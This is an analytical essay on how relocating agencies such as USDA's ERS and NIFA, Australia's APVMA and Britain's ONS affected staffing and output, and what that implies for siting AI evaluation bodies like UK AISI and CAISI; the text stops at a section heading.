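The courts stopped most of the USDA moves before anyone could count how many staff would leave. The department had asked Congress to authorise the reorganisation in its 2026 budget. Congress refused and barred it from spending money on moving offices without approval from the appropriations committees. Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled that their claims did not belong in an older case about federal layoffs, so they filed a new one. On 13 October a different federal judge in San Francisco blocked the department from moving about 2,600 employees while that case proceeds (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*).

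The judge found that the department was spending money on purposes Congress had not authorised, according to YubaNet's *Court Orders Stop to USDA Reorganization* (2026), which carried a statement from one of the plaintiffs. The order covers the research agencies, food assistance, foreign trade, rural development and farm programmes, but the list does not include the Forest Service. Moves within the Washington area are still allowed. In November the judge declined to lift the order. By then the Natural Resources Conservation Service had sent staff relocation notices that seemed to breach it, and had to send corrections (Heckman, 2026, *USDA’s request to lift stay on employee relocations denied by federal judge*). On 4 December the department asked the judge to clarify the order's scope, which the plaintiffs' lawyers called an attempt to narrow it drastically (Heckman, 2026, *USDA asks court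 to clarify stay on employee relocations*).

GAO tried to review the planning behind USDA's employee relocations, but USDA did not respond to requests for whatever analysis it had done, so the extent of that analysis is unknown (*Department of Agriculture*, November 2026). Rollins dismissed the review as "veiled partisan shenanigans", according to Heckman's *Planning behind USDA employee relocations ‘unknown,’ after agency chief rebuffs watchdog’s review* (2026).

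The review also reports that USDA's workforce fell by 20%, from about 91,000 to about 73,000, between December 2024 and March 2026, but this figure does not measure how many staff left because of the relocations. The count ends before the agencies announced their plans in the spring and before staff received the letters that followed. Most of those who left in 2025 took voluntary payments to resign or retire, which the department offered across the country. Some Washington staff may have left early because of the July 2025 announcement, but even if all 2,600 had done so, they would account for only about a seventh of the fall. NIFA shrank by 41%, more than any other USDA agency, though most of its staff were already in Kansas City.

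## What happens to the agency's work afterwards?

An agency that loses most of its specialists produces less for a year or two. ERS and NIFA, which moved to Kansas City in 2019, had roughly regained their old output by 2021. By then their staff were much less experienced, and ERS had gone more than two years without its usual reviews of data quality. Problems at the APVMA and the ONS lasted longer, but it is harder to tell how much the moves caused them.

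### ERS and NIFA

ERS's research reports are its most thorough work and can take up to two years to write. NIFA distributes about $2 billion a year in research grants, so GAO measured how quickly it processed them. The early counts of ERS reports in the table come from the USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Research Integrity and Capacity* (2020), and the other figures come from GAO. All years are fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

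| Measure | Before the move | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERS research reports published | 38 in 2018 | 25 in 2019, then 10 in the first eight months of 2020 | close to earlier levels in 2021 |
| NIFA competitive grants, median time to fund | 205 days for 2018 proposals | 235 days for 2019 proposals | faster for 2020 proposals than in any of the previous five years |
| NIFA formula grants with a first payment by 31 March | 99% in 2019 | none in 2020 | 100% in 2021 |

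ERS's output fell by a third before the move took effect on the last day of fiscal 2019. Many economists had already left by then. A 35-day federal shutdown the previous winter, which closed much of USDA, probably also held up some reports. But output kept falling in 2020, and an ERS official told the inspectors that staff losses were the reason.

ERS gave priority to its outlook reports, short forecasts for crop and livestock markets that the law requires and that take about four weeks to prepare. It published as many of them as before, so the whole cut fell on its long research.

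NIFA's worst delay happened because seven of its eight budget staff left in fiscal 2019. Formula grants go to universities and states by a fixed calculation, without competition, yet NIFA had made no payments on the 454 due in 2020 by the end of March. It borrowed five budget staff from another agency, hired replacements, and had paid nearly all the grants by the end of May, about two months late. Competitive grants also slowed, but this is weaker evidence against the move because the slowdown began before most of the staff left. NIFA had funded 83% of its 2017 competitive grants by the following March, but only 65% of its 2018 ones.

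Both agencies then hired heavily. ERS had 168 economists in September 2021, slightly more than three years earlier. In fiscal 2022 it published 161 reports and 112 journal articles, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *ERS Annual Report FY 2022*. The 161 reports include newsletters and magazine features, so they can't be compared with the 38 research reports of 2018. Staff satisfaction also recovered. ERS's score in a ranking of federal workplaces fell from 67 to 37 in the year of the move and reached 79 in 2021, no doubt partly because the people who most resented the move had left.

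### What the counts miss

GAO counted ERS's reports but did not assess their quality, and there are reasons to think quality recovered more slowly than quantity. Between October 2018 and February 2020, the number of ERS economists with doctorates fell from 105 to 65. The two senior grades that held most of its experienced researchers shrank from 87 people to 40. ERS could restore its staff numbers within two years, but not the experience it had lost. Because reports take a long time to produce, some of those published that year may also have been started under economists who had since left.

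Since 2014, a panel of ERS staff had reviewed the agency's published data against federal standards, such as those for objectivity and transparency. The panel did no reviews between July 2019 and the winter of 2021–22 because ERS put its remaining staff on more urgent work. An official said that ordinary peer review had covered the gap but could not produce documents to show it. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Economic Research Service's Data Product Review Council Review Process* (2022) concluded that users had "reduced assurance" about the data. The inspectors did not find errors, but ERS was less likely to find any itself without the reviews. ERS did not mention the pause on its website.

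At BLM, headquarters staff write the guidance that field offices follow. Staff told GAO in 2021 that headquarters vacancies had delayed new guidance and answers to questions about existing guidance. That is plausible given how many posts were empty, but interviews can't establish how long the delays lasted or when they ended.

### Did the move cause the APVMA's problems?

The APVMA has to assess each application to sell a pesticide or veterinary medicine within a legal time limit. It moved from Canberra to Armidale between April 2017 and June 2019. The share of assessments finished on time, the usual measure of its work, rose during the move from 60% in 2016–17 to 73% in 2017–18, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Performance of the APVMA*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's report. In 2017–18, 36% of its permanent staff left.

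The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The government announced the move in June 2016, and national auditors found that the regulator's timeliness, after two better years, slipped again in the six months to March 2017, so the 60% may already include some damage from the move. An association of veterinary manufacturers told senators that about 80% of applications were simple ones, which the APVMA mostly finished on time, while the rest ran late. Chemical companies told Grain Producers Australia, a farm lobby, that several new products were at least a year past the legal deadline. The lobby put the cost to growers at between $200 million and $500 million. Both groups wanted faster approvals, so the dollar figure deserves little weight, but their account of which applications were late fits the loss of experienced scientists. The APVMA estimated that training a regulatory scientist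 takes three years, and others said up to five. Companies complained that newer assessors asked questions already answered in the application.

However, the APVMA was missing deadlines long before anyone proposed moving it to Armidale. Auditors reported in 2006 that it was not finishing all its assessments on time. In 2017 they found staff tracking applications in separate spreadsheets, without a proper quality control system. Foreign regulators had delays too. The European Commission met its deadlines for pesticide ingredients 75% of the time in 2016, and British evaluations took 70% longer in 2015 than in 2007. Some applications would have been late even if the regulator had stayed in Canberra.

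The move did delay the APVMA's efforts to fix existing problems. The agency suspended work on its quality-control system in December 2016, a month after the government ordered it to relocate, and later postponed the system until after the move to Armidale. Its chief executive said in 2017 that staff departures had brought "many underlying historical faults to the surface".

The regulator's problems continued after the move. In 2023 the agriculture minister asked Ken Matthews to evaluate the regulator after allegations of misconduct there. Matthews concluded in *Future structure and governance arrangements for the APVMA* (2023) that the relocation had "serious impacts" on performance and culture, which grew over the following years, but was "by no means the only contributing factor". The chief executive had resigned shortly after the move was announced, and the regulator soon had its third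 chief executive. Administrators who knew government procurement and hiring had also left. An earlier investigation by the law firm Clayton Utz had found weak procurement, including a long and costly attempt to improve the regulator's computer systems that was still failing.

Meanwhile, managers moved resources from enforcement to approving new products, and ministers had encouraged the emphasis on fast approvals. By 2023, eight people were reviewing whether older chemicals were still safe, while 89 managed registrations. Some of those reviews had been open for more than 17 years, since about a decade before the move. Matthews could not observe an APVMA that stayed in Canberra, so nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. The evidence that the move was responsible is strongest for the loss of scientists and administrators, which followed directly from it, and weaker for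 the neglect of enforcement, which managers and ministers could have chosen in any city.

### Did the move damage Britain's statistics?

Reviewers of the ONS have disagreed in a similar way. In a 2016 review of Britain's economic statistics for the government, the economist Charles Bean judged that the loss of expertise in the move to Newport had harmed the office's capability and the quality of its statistics over the following decade.

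By 2025 the ONS had serious problems again, after errors in its trade and price figures and the collapse of its main employment survey. Devereux (2025), in *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, blamed senior managers' choices over several years. They had won money for ambitious new programmes while the teams producing the core statistics lacked resources, and they were reluctant to hear bad news. The trade error came from software that staff had already reported as a risk. The employment survey failed after managers cut the interviewer budget mid-year to cover overspending elsewhere, then dropped the extra households added during the pandemic. The ONS suspended the survey's results in October 2023.

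Among further problems, Devereux noted that the ONS's offices were "mostly outside major cities" and that its analysts earned less than those in other departments, which made it hard to recruit and keep skilled people. The move to Newport was not among the causes he stressed.

Bean and Devereux may both be right, since they were explaining failures about a decade apart. Most of the people who refused to move had left nearly twenty years before the 2023 failure, which is long enough to train replacements. Newport is also not too remote for good work. The ONS ran a highly regarded COVID infection survey and a successful census in 2021, though by then it was also rebuilding a presence in London.

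Moving an agency can therefore do two kinds of harm. Experienced staff leave all at once, and the agency recovers as it hires and trains replacements. The agency may also end up in a city where specialists are hard to hire, which remains a problem for as long as it stays there. ERS and NIFA suffered mainly from the sudden loss of staff, while the ONS's more recent trouble with recruitment looks like the lasting kind of harm. The APVMA seems to have had both problems.

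### The missing departures in USDA's $300 million estimate

USDA, working with the consultancy Ernst & Young, forecast that moving ERS and NIFA to Kansas City would save nearly $300 million in rent and salaries over 15 years. They compared these costs in Washington and four possible new locations, and Kansas City was 11% cheaper than Washington. The saving was about $194 million in present value, which adjusts for a future dollar being worth less than a dollar today.

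The calculation used existing staff numbers throughout, which in effect assumed that nobody would leave because of the move. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that this left out the costs of recruiting and training replacements, of losing departing staff's knowledge, and of lower output and disruption while posts are empty. USDA had reason to expect these costs, because ERS employees had estimated in briefing papers written before the decision that 65 to 75% of their colleagues would leave if the agency moved beyond commuting distance.

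Officials told GAO that they had left out departures because they expected about the same number at all four locations, so counting them would not have changed the ranking. That could justify ignoring departures when choosing between Indianapolis and Kansas City, but not when telling taxpayers how much cheaper Kansas City would be than staying in Washington, where no one would leave because of a move. USDA also never tested the assumption by surveying staff about which places they would accept, even though NIFA employees had warned that retention would depend on the city. It had earlier ruled out the wider Washington region because of its high cost of living, which eliminated any sites to which existing staff might have commuted.

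According to GAO, analysts should compare all the relevant options, including doing nothing. They should quantify the important effects and explain how any they can't quantify might change the comparison. They should also justify their assumptions and show how much the result depends on each one. For USDA, this would have meant calculating the saving with, say, no departures, a third of staff leaving and three-quarters leaving, and publishing the results for each city.

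USDA's omission made its estimate of the saving too high, but it doesn't prove that the move lost money. About 280 people left the two agencies in fiscal 2019, compared with about 60 the year before, so the move probably drove out some 215 to 220 that year. Those departures would have had to cost about $900,000 each to cancel a saving of $194 million. Recruiting and training a replacement almost certainly costs much less, so the saving disappears only if the lost research was worth a great deal, as the Agricultural and Applied Economics Association argued.

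USDA neither accepted nor rejected these findings. In its March 2022 reply, it objected to the standards that GAO had used. The Secretary had chosen Kansas City in June 2019, before the White House budget office issued the guidance on evidence that GAO cited, and the law behind that guidance doesn't mention moving offices. USDA also objected to having to "jump through the hoops" of an auditor that works for Congress. GAO agreed that the department didn't have to produce an economic analysis, but maintained that an agency that chooses to do one should follow good practice. USDA's legal point is fair, but its letter didn't defend the assumption that everyone would stay.

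### An illustration for an AI evaluator

The same arithmetic can show how long an AI evaluation body might take to recover. As an invented example, suppose a body with 100 staff moves to another city and 25 of them go with it. It hires four people a month, each of whom takes six months to reach full output, and nobody else leaves.

The body has 75 posts to fill. At four a month, that takes about 19 months. The last recruits then need six months to become fully productive, so full output returns about 25 months after the move.

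Output would recover more slowly than headcount. After a year the body would have 73 staff, but they would do the work of only 59 if each recruit's output rises steadily from nothing to the full amount over six months. Over the whole period, the body would lose about as much work as a full staff of 100 does in ten months.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Posts refilled | Full output |
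|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 25 months |
| 50 staff move instead of 25 | 13 months | 19 months |
| Two hires a month instead of four | 38 months | 44 months |
| Three years to reach full output instead of six months | 19 months | 55 months |

Four hires a month is probably optimistic. ERS hired 71 people in its first year after the move and NIFA hired 108. Scaled from each agency's size before the move to a body of 100, those rates are about two and three hires a month. Officials at both agencies said that losing so many managers had slowed recruitment. ERS had fewer staff two years after the move than before it, and passed its old total only in the third year.

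The six months of training is harder to judge. An engineer who arrives from an AI company might be useful within weeks, while someone who has to learn both biology and how to test a model's knowledge of it could take as long to train as one of the APVMA's scientists. Assuming that nobody else leaves is certainly too generous, especially for staff who see the job as a short tour of duty. If one person quits each month, net hiring falls from four a month to three, and refilling the posts takes 25 months instead of 19.

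AI developers would keep releasing models while the body recovered. Mythos, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came up for testing within about four months in 2026. If models worth testing keep appearing every month or two, a body that takes 25 months to recover would face more than a dozen of them while short of staff. An ERS study of farm incomes is still useful if it comes out a year late, but a safety test of a year-old model is much less useful, because people have been using the model for months and its developer may have replaced it.

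Averages also don't show which work stops. CAISSI can afford perhaps forty people across six teams. If the chemistry and biology team lost most of its members, as NIFA's budget office did, its testing could stop altogether even if the other five teams kept nearly everyone.

Short-staffed managers would probably protect the tests that ministers and companies are waiting for, as ERS protected its outlook reports. They would be more likely to put off designing new tests and checking whether the old ones still work. The body could then publish results on schedule for a year or more while its tests became less reliable, and outsiders would have little way of noticing.

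## Can an agency hire scarce experts in its new location?

The 25-month recovery in the invented example requires hiring four people a month, and whether a body can do that depends partly on its new city. ERS and NIFA hired more than 300 people in their first two years in Kansas City, and by mid-2022 they had more permanent staff than before the move. The APVMA found it much harder to replace its scientists in Armidale. The Kansas City metropolitan area has about two million people and Armidale has about 25,000, which explains part of the difference. The agencies also needed different skills, and the American ones did much of their hiring during the pandemic, when recruits could work from home.

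### Why specialists gather in a few cities

Alfred Marshall argued in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that employers go where they can choose among workers with the skill they need, and skilled workers go where many employers want that skill. The result is a thick labour market, a place with many employers and many workers in one specialism. By contrast, he wrote, the owner of an isolated factory has trouble finding specialists, and a specialist who loses a job there has nowhere nearby to look for another.

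Paul Krugman illustrated the idea with a numerical example in *Geography and Trade* (1991). Two firms need the same kind of worker, 125 each in a good year and 75 in a bad one, and there are 200 such workers. If the firms are in separate towns with 100 workers each, a firm can't fill 25 jobs in a good year and has no work for 25 people in a bad one. Workers one firm doesn't need can fill the other's vacancies if the firms share a town. If each firm's good and bad years are equally likely and independent of the other's, an average of 25 workers are idle when the firms are apart and 12.5 when they are together.

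A specialised agency in a small town is worse off than either firm, because no other local employer hires the same kind of people. Anyone who moves there for the job has to move again to change employers. To attract them, the agency has to offer something extra, such as higher pay, more interesting work or cheaper housing.

Among APVMA staff against moving to Armidale, 75% said that a partner would struggle to find work there and 72% cited limited opportunities for career progression, according to Parliament of Australia's *The APVMA's performance of its functions under the order*. Another reason, mentioned by 58%, was strong ties to the Canberra region. A witness told senators that the agency had been most surprised by how many decisions depended on partners' jobs elsewhere in the public service.

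The lack of other employers also makes staff who have settled in a small town less likely to quit. Britain's Patent Office saved twice as much on staff as it had hoped after moving to Newport, mainly because fewer people quit. An agency that can attract people for a whole career might accept slower hiring in exchange for keeping them longer.

That exchange suits an AI evaluator badly if its staff expect to stay only briefly. If a household would want $30,000 to put up with the cost and trouble of moving, one move spread over a ten-year career costs $3,000 a year. Someone who comes for two years and then leaves for a job elsewhere has to move twice, which costs $30,000 a year. An engineer who already lives near the office, in a city with other AI employers, doesn't have to move to take the job or to leave it.

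### ERS and NIFA in Kansas City

ERS hired 137 permanent staff in the two fiscal years after the move, and NIFA hired 186. By May 2022, the two agencies had made about 450 hires since relocating, according to Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack. Federal News Network reported that he put their combined workforce at 650 and their goal at 750. GAO counted 608 permanent full-time staff that June, up from 561 before the move. Vilsack's total may be higher because it included temporary staff.

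In 2018 the agencies identified severe staff shortages, and the Office of Personnel Management granted them direct-hire authority for critical jobs such as biological scientist. An agency with this authority still has to advertise a job, but it can then hire any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking everyone who applied. A government AI evaluator could use the same kind of exemption in any city, so it shouldn't count as an advantage of Kansas City.

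GAO's figures for specialists in post at the end of each fiscal year show that some jobs were much easier to fill than others:

| Specialists | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS economists | 194 | 165 | 131 | 129 | 168 |
| NIFA biological scientists | 71 | 70 | 58 | 63 | 82 |
| NIFA grants managers | 27 | 17 | 11 | 30 | 29 |

NIFA nearly tripled its grants managers in a year. ERS had slightly fewer economists at the end of its first year in Kansas City than at the start, and did not catch up until the second year. This delay is not surprising, because economists with doctorates are scarcer than grants managers and many change jobs through a yearly hiring round.

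The new staff did not leave unusually fast. In fiscal 2021 the two agencies together lost 41 people, about 11% of those employed at the start of the year, which is close to their turnover rate before the move was announced. But most staff were working from home that year, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would have felt about commuting to an office in Kansas City.

Recruits also take time to become useful, and the remaining staff have to cover for them. In early 2021 Rucker, a NIFA employee, told the public radio station WFDD about going from two or three programmes to as many as seven and being two years behind. Kitty Smith Evans, a former head of ERS, told Federal News Network that recruitment is harder still in a place that doesn't meet candidates' expectations. She also said that with so many newcomers there was "no institutional memory".

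### How much of the recovery was remote work?

USDA told its staff to telework as much as possible from March 2020, six months after the move. HuffPost's *How Will Trump Sabotage Government?* attributes much of the recovery in staffing to remote work. The evidence for this is strong for NIFA after mid-2021 and weaker otherwise.

In September 2021 nearly all of NIFA's staff and about two-thirds of ERS's had Kansas City as their official workplace, so the agencies had filled several hundred posts there, at least on paper. Laura Dodson, an ERS economist and union leader, had asked for an end to the rule that tied new hires to Kansas City. That November, USDA began to allow some job adverts with a negotiable location. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, and officials said such posts seemed to attract more candidates. NIFA's permanent staff grew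 by 77 over almost the same months. Some of the remote recruits must have replaced people who left, but NIFA would probably have grown much more slowly if it had insisted on Kansas City. ERS hired only five people into permanently remote posts.

An agency that relies on remote posts needs the next government to keep allowing them. President Trump sought to reverse federal remote work by executive order at the start of his second term. A recruit who took a NIFA job because it could be done from Georgia would then have had to choose between moving and leaving, much as staff did in 2019.

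The move to Kansas City also changed who worked at the agencies. As at NIFA, Black employees' share of staff fell at ERS, from 22% to 9% between 2018 and 2021. White employees' share rose from 63% to 75% at ERS and from 38% to 65% at NIFA. Population differences probably explain part of the change, because agencies hire many of their staff locally and Black residents make up roughly a quarter of the Washington region's population but only about an eighth of Kansas City's. Recruitment practices may explain some of the rest, since GAO found that neither agency had a formal diversity plan before or after the move.

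USDA said the move would help it attract well-qualified people with a background in agriculture, many of them from the state universities that specialise in it, but it never set a measure for this. The agencies refilled their posts, but nobody can say whether the new staff were better qualified than the people they would have hired in Washington.

### The APVMA's scientists

The APVMA would have struggled to replace its regulatory scientists anywhere. Kareena Arthy, then the chief executive, warned the minister in 2015 that most of these specialists already worked for governments or chemical companies, and that university graduates and academics lacked the necessary skills. She thought the agency would need at least 55 to 60 new scientists and doubted it could find them "in a capital city let alone a regional centre".

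By December 2016, a month after the government ordered the move, the agency had lost half of the team that assesses chemical residues. Arthy told chemical companies that it had "exhausted all avenues" for replacing them quickly, according to the Parliament of Australia. Yet AgroPages' *APVMA's relocation in full swing* reported that a recruitment round that month drew over 200 applications. Both accounts can be true, because the vacancies were across the whole agency and many applicants may not have been scientists. Two months later, Arthy told senators that it was "proving challenging" to find recruits who would move to Armidale.

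In November 2018, two years after the order, the agency had 90 posts for regulatory scientists. Six scientists had relocated from Canberra, the agency had recruited 20 in Armidale, and about 40 were working from a temporary satellite office in Canberra. That left about 24 posts empty or unaccounted for.

Hiring then improved. When the permanent building opened, almost 130 staff worked there, and more than half of the agency's 96 regulatory scientists lived in Armidale, according to Barnaby Joyce's *APVMA relocation to Armidale official*. Joyce had chosen Armidale, so he had reason to present the numbers well, but they imply at least 49 scientists in the city, up from 26 in late 2018. A small city can attract scientists if an agency is prepared to train them. But training takes years, and the agency had already lost many of the people who could do it.

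The APVMA also struggled to fill jobs that are easy to fill in a capital. In his 2023 evaluation, Matthews found that Armidale had few candidates with experience of government procurement, contracts or personnel work. Many of these posts stayed empty or went to junior staff acting above their grade, and some recruits may not have known the rules they were supposed to follow because their induction was poor. Canberra has thousands of people with this experience because it has so many government departments. An AI evaluator would also need such people to buy computing, arrange security vetting and write agreements with companies.

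An agency that hires successfully in its new city gains a new group of staff who don't want to move. When Matthews recommended a gradual return to Canberra, partly to make experienced staff easier to find, 144 of the agency's 203 staff worked in Armidale. The proposal worried them much as the original move had worried their predecessors. In an informal survey, 43% said they would ask to work remotely and about one in five said they would look for another job.

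### Did the ONS build a pool of statisticians in Newport?

The ONS has had nearly twenty years to build a supply of specialists around Newport, and it has only partly succeeded. It opened its data science campus there and trained many statisticians of its own. But when it wanted closer links with academic economists in 2017, it funded the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a research centre at an institute in London.

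Newport is less isolated than Armidale. Cardiff, with its universities and the Welsh government, is about twelve miles away, so a statistician who leaves the ONS has some other job options nearby. Yet the ONS had the recruitment trouble that Devereux described in 2025. He mentioned its locations and its lower pay together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. If the ONS had matched other departments' salaries, Newport might have looked like a better choice.

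A large agency can create its own thick labour market, as supporters of dispersal sometimes hope, only if other employers who want the same skills follow it. Few did when the ONS brought roughly a thousand posts to Newport, so an evaluator with 200 staff shouldn't count on doing better.

### Can remote work make up for a poor site?

The most careful evidence on letting specialists live where they like comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *Work-From-Anywhere* (Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson, 2021) studied patent examiners who worked from home most of the week but had to visit the office in Alexandria, Virginia, every week. From January 2012, they could apply to live anywhere in the mainland United States more than 50 miles from the office. They kept the same pay but had to cover the cost of a few trips back each year.

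Managers and the examiners' union agreed on a monthly quota for the scheme, and applicants who missed a place had to wait. An examiner's starting month therefore depended on when a place came up, which created a natural experiment. Choudhury and colleagues found that past performance did not predict how long people waited. They then compared the output of 831 examiners before and after the switch, allowing for seniority and the difficulty of their cases.

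Examiners completed 0.57 more actions a month, a 4.4% increase on an average of about 13. Requests to re-examine applications, the study's measure of rework, did not rise. When the researchers randomly shuffled the starting months 500 times, no shuffle produced an effect as large.

The whole gain in output came from examiners who lived more than 75 miles from the office, most of whom had probably moved. Those living 50 to 75 miles away also no longer had to commute each week, but their output didn't rise. This suggests that people worked harder because they could live where they preferred, perhaps because few other employers then allowed that. Examiners were also less likely to quit after joining the scheme.

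The result has limits that matter for an AI evaluator. Everyone in the study was a volunteer who had spent at least two years in the office and performed satisfactorily before working from home. The study compared them with people who worked at home for most of the week, so it can't show what happens when a team leaves a shared office. Patent examiners also work largely alone on their own applications. Choudhury and colleagues warn that where staff depend more on one another, coordination problems could cancel out the gain.

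Like patent examiners, some evaluators can do most of their work alone, such as a statistician checking whether a benchmark measures what its makers intended or an engineer maintaining testing software. But the four experts at UK AISI who got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax worked as a team, and a newcomer would probably learn such methods faster by sitting with them.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to remote work than it may seem, because patent examiners handle confidential material from home. Most patent applications stay unpublished for 18 months. However, staff have to read classified information in secure government facilities, and a company might refuse to let testers use an unreleased model from home.

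The two-year rule would be awkward for an evaluation body to copy, because a specialist on a two-year tour of duty would qualify to live anywhere at about the time they were due to leave. The body could instead hire people directly into remote jobs, as NIFA did. NIFA's record is somewhat encouraging, since it processed its 2020 grant proposals unusually quickly even though most of its staff were new and working from home. But that success may not carry over to AI evaluation, because grant processing follows a set procedure and methods for testing AI models are still changing.

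Remote work also requires preparation. Arthy planned to let the APVMA's scientists stay in Canberra and work from home, but told senators that this would mean rebuilding the agency's computer systems. The government had provided A$288,000 to design and cost a digital strategy, but the system would cost millions. Staff asked how teams spread across the region would collaborate. By mid-2018 Arthy's successor, Chris Parker, had concluded that telework, outside assessors and recruitment in Armidale together had not reduced the risks enough.

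### Where AI evaluators could find their staff

An AI evaluation body recruits from several labour markets. In December 2025 CAISI invited interest from software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts, biosecurity specialists, computational and structural biologists, and people who know how to measure AI systems in real use. No single American city is the best place to hire all of these specialists.

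The San Francisco area is the obvious place to recruit people who have built frontier AI. Washington has an advantage in recruiting experts in cyber and biological security. The National Security Agency and the army's main laboratory for dangerous pathogens are in Maryland, within commuting distance of some Washington suburbs, and many of their staff and contractors already hold security clearances. CAISI has an office in each area, so it can recruit from both groups.

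London has more of these advantages. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, and ministers are close by. But Britain's signals intelligence agency is in Cheltenham and its chemical and biological defence laboratory is at Porton Down in Wiltshire, so UK AISI also has to recruit some experts from outside London.

The usual salary range for UK AISI's red team stops at £145,000, or about $193,000, which is close to the 2025 maximum of $195,200 on the standard American federal pay scale. Federal salaries include a larger local supplement in San Francisco than in Washington, but the maximum is the same, so the most senior staff on that scale earn no more in San Francisco, the more expensive city.

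Moving to a cheaper city would do little to close the pay gap with companies for the specialists who are hardest to recruit. An engineer who gave up a package worth $1 million a year for a government salary of $190,000 would recover less than 4% of the difference by saving $30,000 a year on housing. Cheaper housing would matter more to junior analysts and administrators, whose outside offers are closer to what the government pays.

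Citizenship rules reduce the number of candidates in every city. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), the think tank MacroPolo estimated that Americans made up only 37% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, while researchers from China made up 38%. MacroPolo judged nationality by where people took their first degree, and some of those from abroad have since become citizens, so the share who could join CAISSI is probably higher than 37%. The rule still excludes a large part of the field, and jobs that need a security clearance exclude more.

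An invented example shows how these limits interact with location. Suppose that 100 people in the country have the right skills, meet the citizenship rule and would accept the salary. Forty of them live near San Francisco and one lives in a small city elsewhere. If one in five people living elsewhere would move for the job, an office near San Francisco could hire from 52 people and an office in the small city from about 21. If dropping the citizenship rule doubled the number of suitable people everywhere, the small city's pool would grow to about 42, roughly 10 fewer than San Francisco had with the rule in place.

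In-person rules, by contrast, make the choice of city matter more. If the body in this example let everyone work remotely, all 100 could apply wherever the office was. CAISI's notice also mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. These arrangements might bring in experts who can't or won't become federal employees, though they probably wouldn't suit classified work.

### Site, budget and political stability

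A good site cannot make up for a small budget. CAISSI has an office in downtown San Francisco, perhaps the best place in the world to hire AI engineers, yet none of its six teams was recruiting at the end of September 2026. CAISSI had $10 million a year and had lost two directors since April. UK AISI, about 5,000 miles from Silicon Valley, had built up a technical staff of more than 100 in under three years with a similar pay ceiling. The UK institute had far more money, looser nationality rules and strong support from successive prime ministers. London also has plenty of AI specialists, so the comparison can't show how the institute would have fared in Newport.

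The number of ERS economists fell by 29 between 2015 and 2018, while the agency was still in Washington, and by another 36 in the two years around the move. A hiring freeze probably accounts for some of the earlier loss. After the move, the Trump administration proposed deep cuts to ERS's staff, which probably discouraged applicants. Most of the recovery came in fiscal 2021, and the Biden administration, which wanted to rebuild the agency, was in office for about two-thirds of that year. ERS stayed in Kansas City throughout the recovery, so a change of location doesn't explain it.

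Political instability is also a greater risk for staff in a city with few similar employers. An AI researcher who loses a government job in San Francisco can look for another without selling a house or changing their children's school, while one who moved to a small city for the job might have to do both. BLM's headquarters left Washington under one president and returned under the next, and USDA now wants to send ERS and NIFA staff west for a second time. A sensible applicant would ask how long the office was likely to stay, and would want better terms if the agency couldn't say.

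## Does distance from the capital reduce influence on policymakers?

An agency outside the capital may lose some influence on policymakers, but probably less than officials in the capital assume. Surveys of Norwegian officials found that agencies outside Oslo had about as much influence as agencies in the city, and that ministries controlled them about as closely. But those agencies had legal powers and a settled place in government, which AI evaluation bodies mostly lack. An office in the capital doesn't guarantee influence. CAISI had one in Washington throughout 2026, but that year the White House gave some AI testing to other agencies and told the centre to stop publishing its reports.

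### How being nearby could help

Officials who work near each other sometimes meet by accident. *Institutional Overlaps and Agency Autonomy*, Kühn's study of Norwegian agencies, lists the canteen, the print room and the local coffee shop as places where this happens. An evaluator who runs into a minister's adviser there can mention a worrying test result before anyone has written it up. Distance also adds travel time to planned meetings. Someone who travels three hours each way for a one-hour meeting loses most of a working day, and will probably skip meetings that seem optional.

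AI evaluators may also have to brief ministers at short notice. If a company announces at noon that its new model can break into corporate networks, a minister who faces questions in Parliament that afternoon needs an explanation first. A video call would often be enough, but officials can discuss classified findings remotely only over secure links, which many offices don't have. A minister's staff may also just ask whoever is in the building.

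Ministers can't check a technical result themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who produced it. Working in the same place may help, because colleagues learn who is careful and who exaggerates when they see each other often. Kühn also cites the organisation theorist James March, who argued that people who work close together come to see their roles in similar ways. This could be a drawback for an evaluator, since a tester who thinks like ministers may be slower to give them bad news.

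Staff can also change jobs between neighbouring offices without moving house. An official might spend a year in a minister's private office and return to the evaluator knowing what ministers ask for and whom to call. Jade Leung could hardly have worked for both UK AISI and the Prime Minister if she had been based in Newport.

### Hardman's price for lost meetings

Departments have often asserted these benefits without measuring them, as when they told Lyons that policy work had to be in London. Sir Henry Hardman's 1973 review tried to estimate the harm from lost contact. The reviewers divided headquarters work into blocks of staff who would have to move together, and surveyed how often each block met people elsewhere. They used this to estimate how much efficiency each block would lose at each possible destination, which they called "communications damage", and weighed that loss against the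 savings on offices and staff. Moving a block that met ministers every day therefore had to save much more to be justified than moving one that rarely met outsiders.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team of 50 would cost £5,000 less per person each year outside London, a saving of £250,000. Two of its staff must attend each of 20 meetings a month in Whitehall in person. If each trip takes four extra hours per person, at £50 an hour, plus £100 per person in fares, each meeting costs £600 more than before, or £144,000 a year in total. The move would still save £106,000 a year, but 35 such meetings a month would cancel the saving.

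At the same £600 a meeting, the £1.3 million a year that UK AISI might save on desks by leaving London would pay for about 2,200 meetings, or nearly nine for each of its 250 staff. Most of its engineers probably go to Whitehall less often than that, so travel costs alone are unlikely to justify keeping the institute in London. The case for staying depends mostly on contact that would stop altogether after a move, such as chance conversations and invitations that go to people nearby. Counting existing meetings gives little idea of what that contact is worth.

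Counting meetings can also exaggerate the harm of moving away from the capital, since some meetings happen only because the people involved work near each other. A new AI evaluation body has no past meetings to count, so its founders would have to guess whom it will need to meet.

### What the Norwegian surveys found

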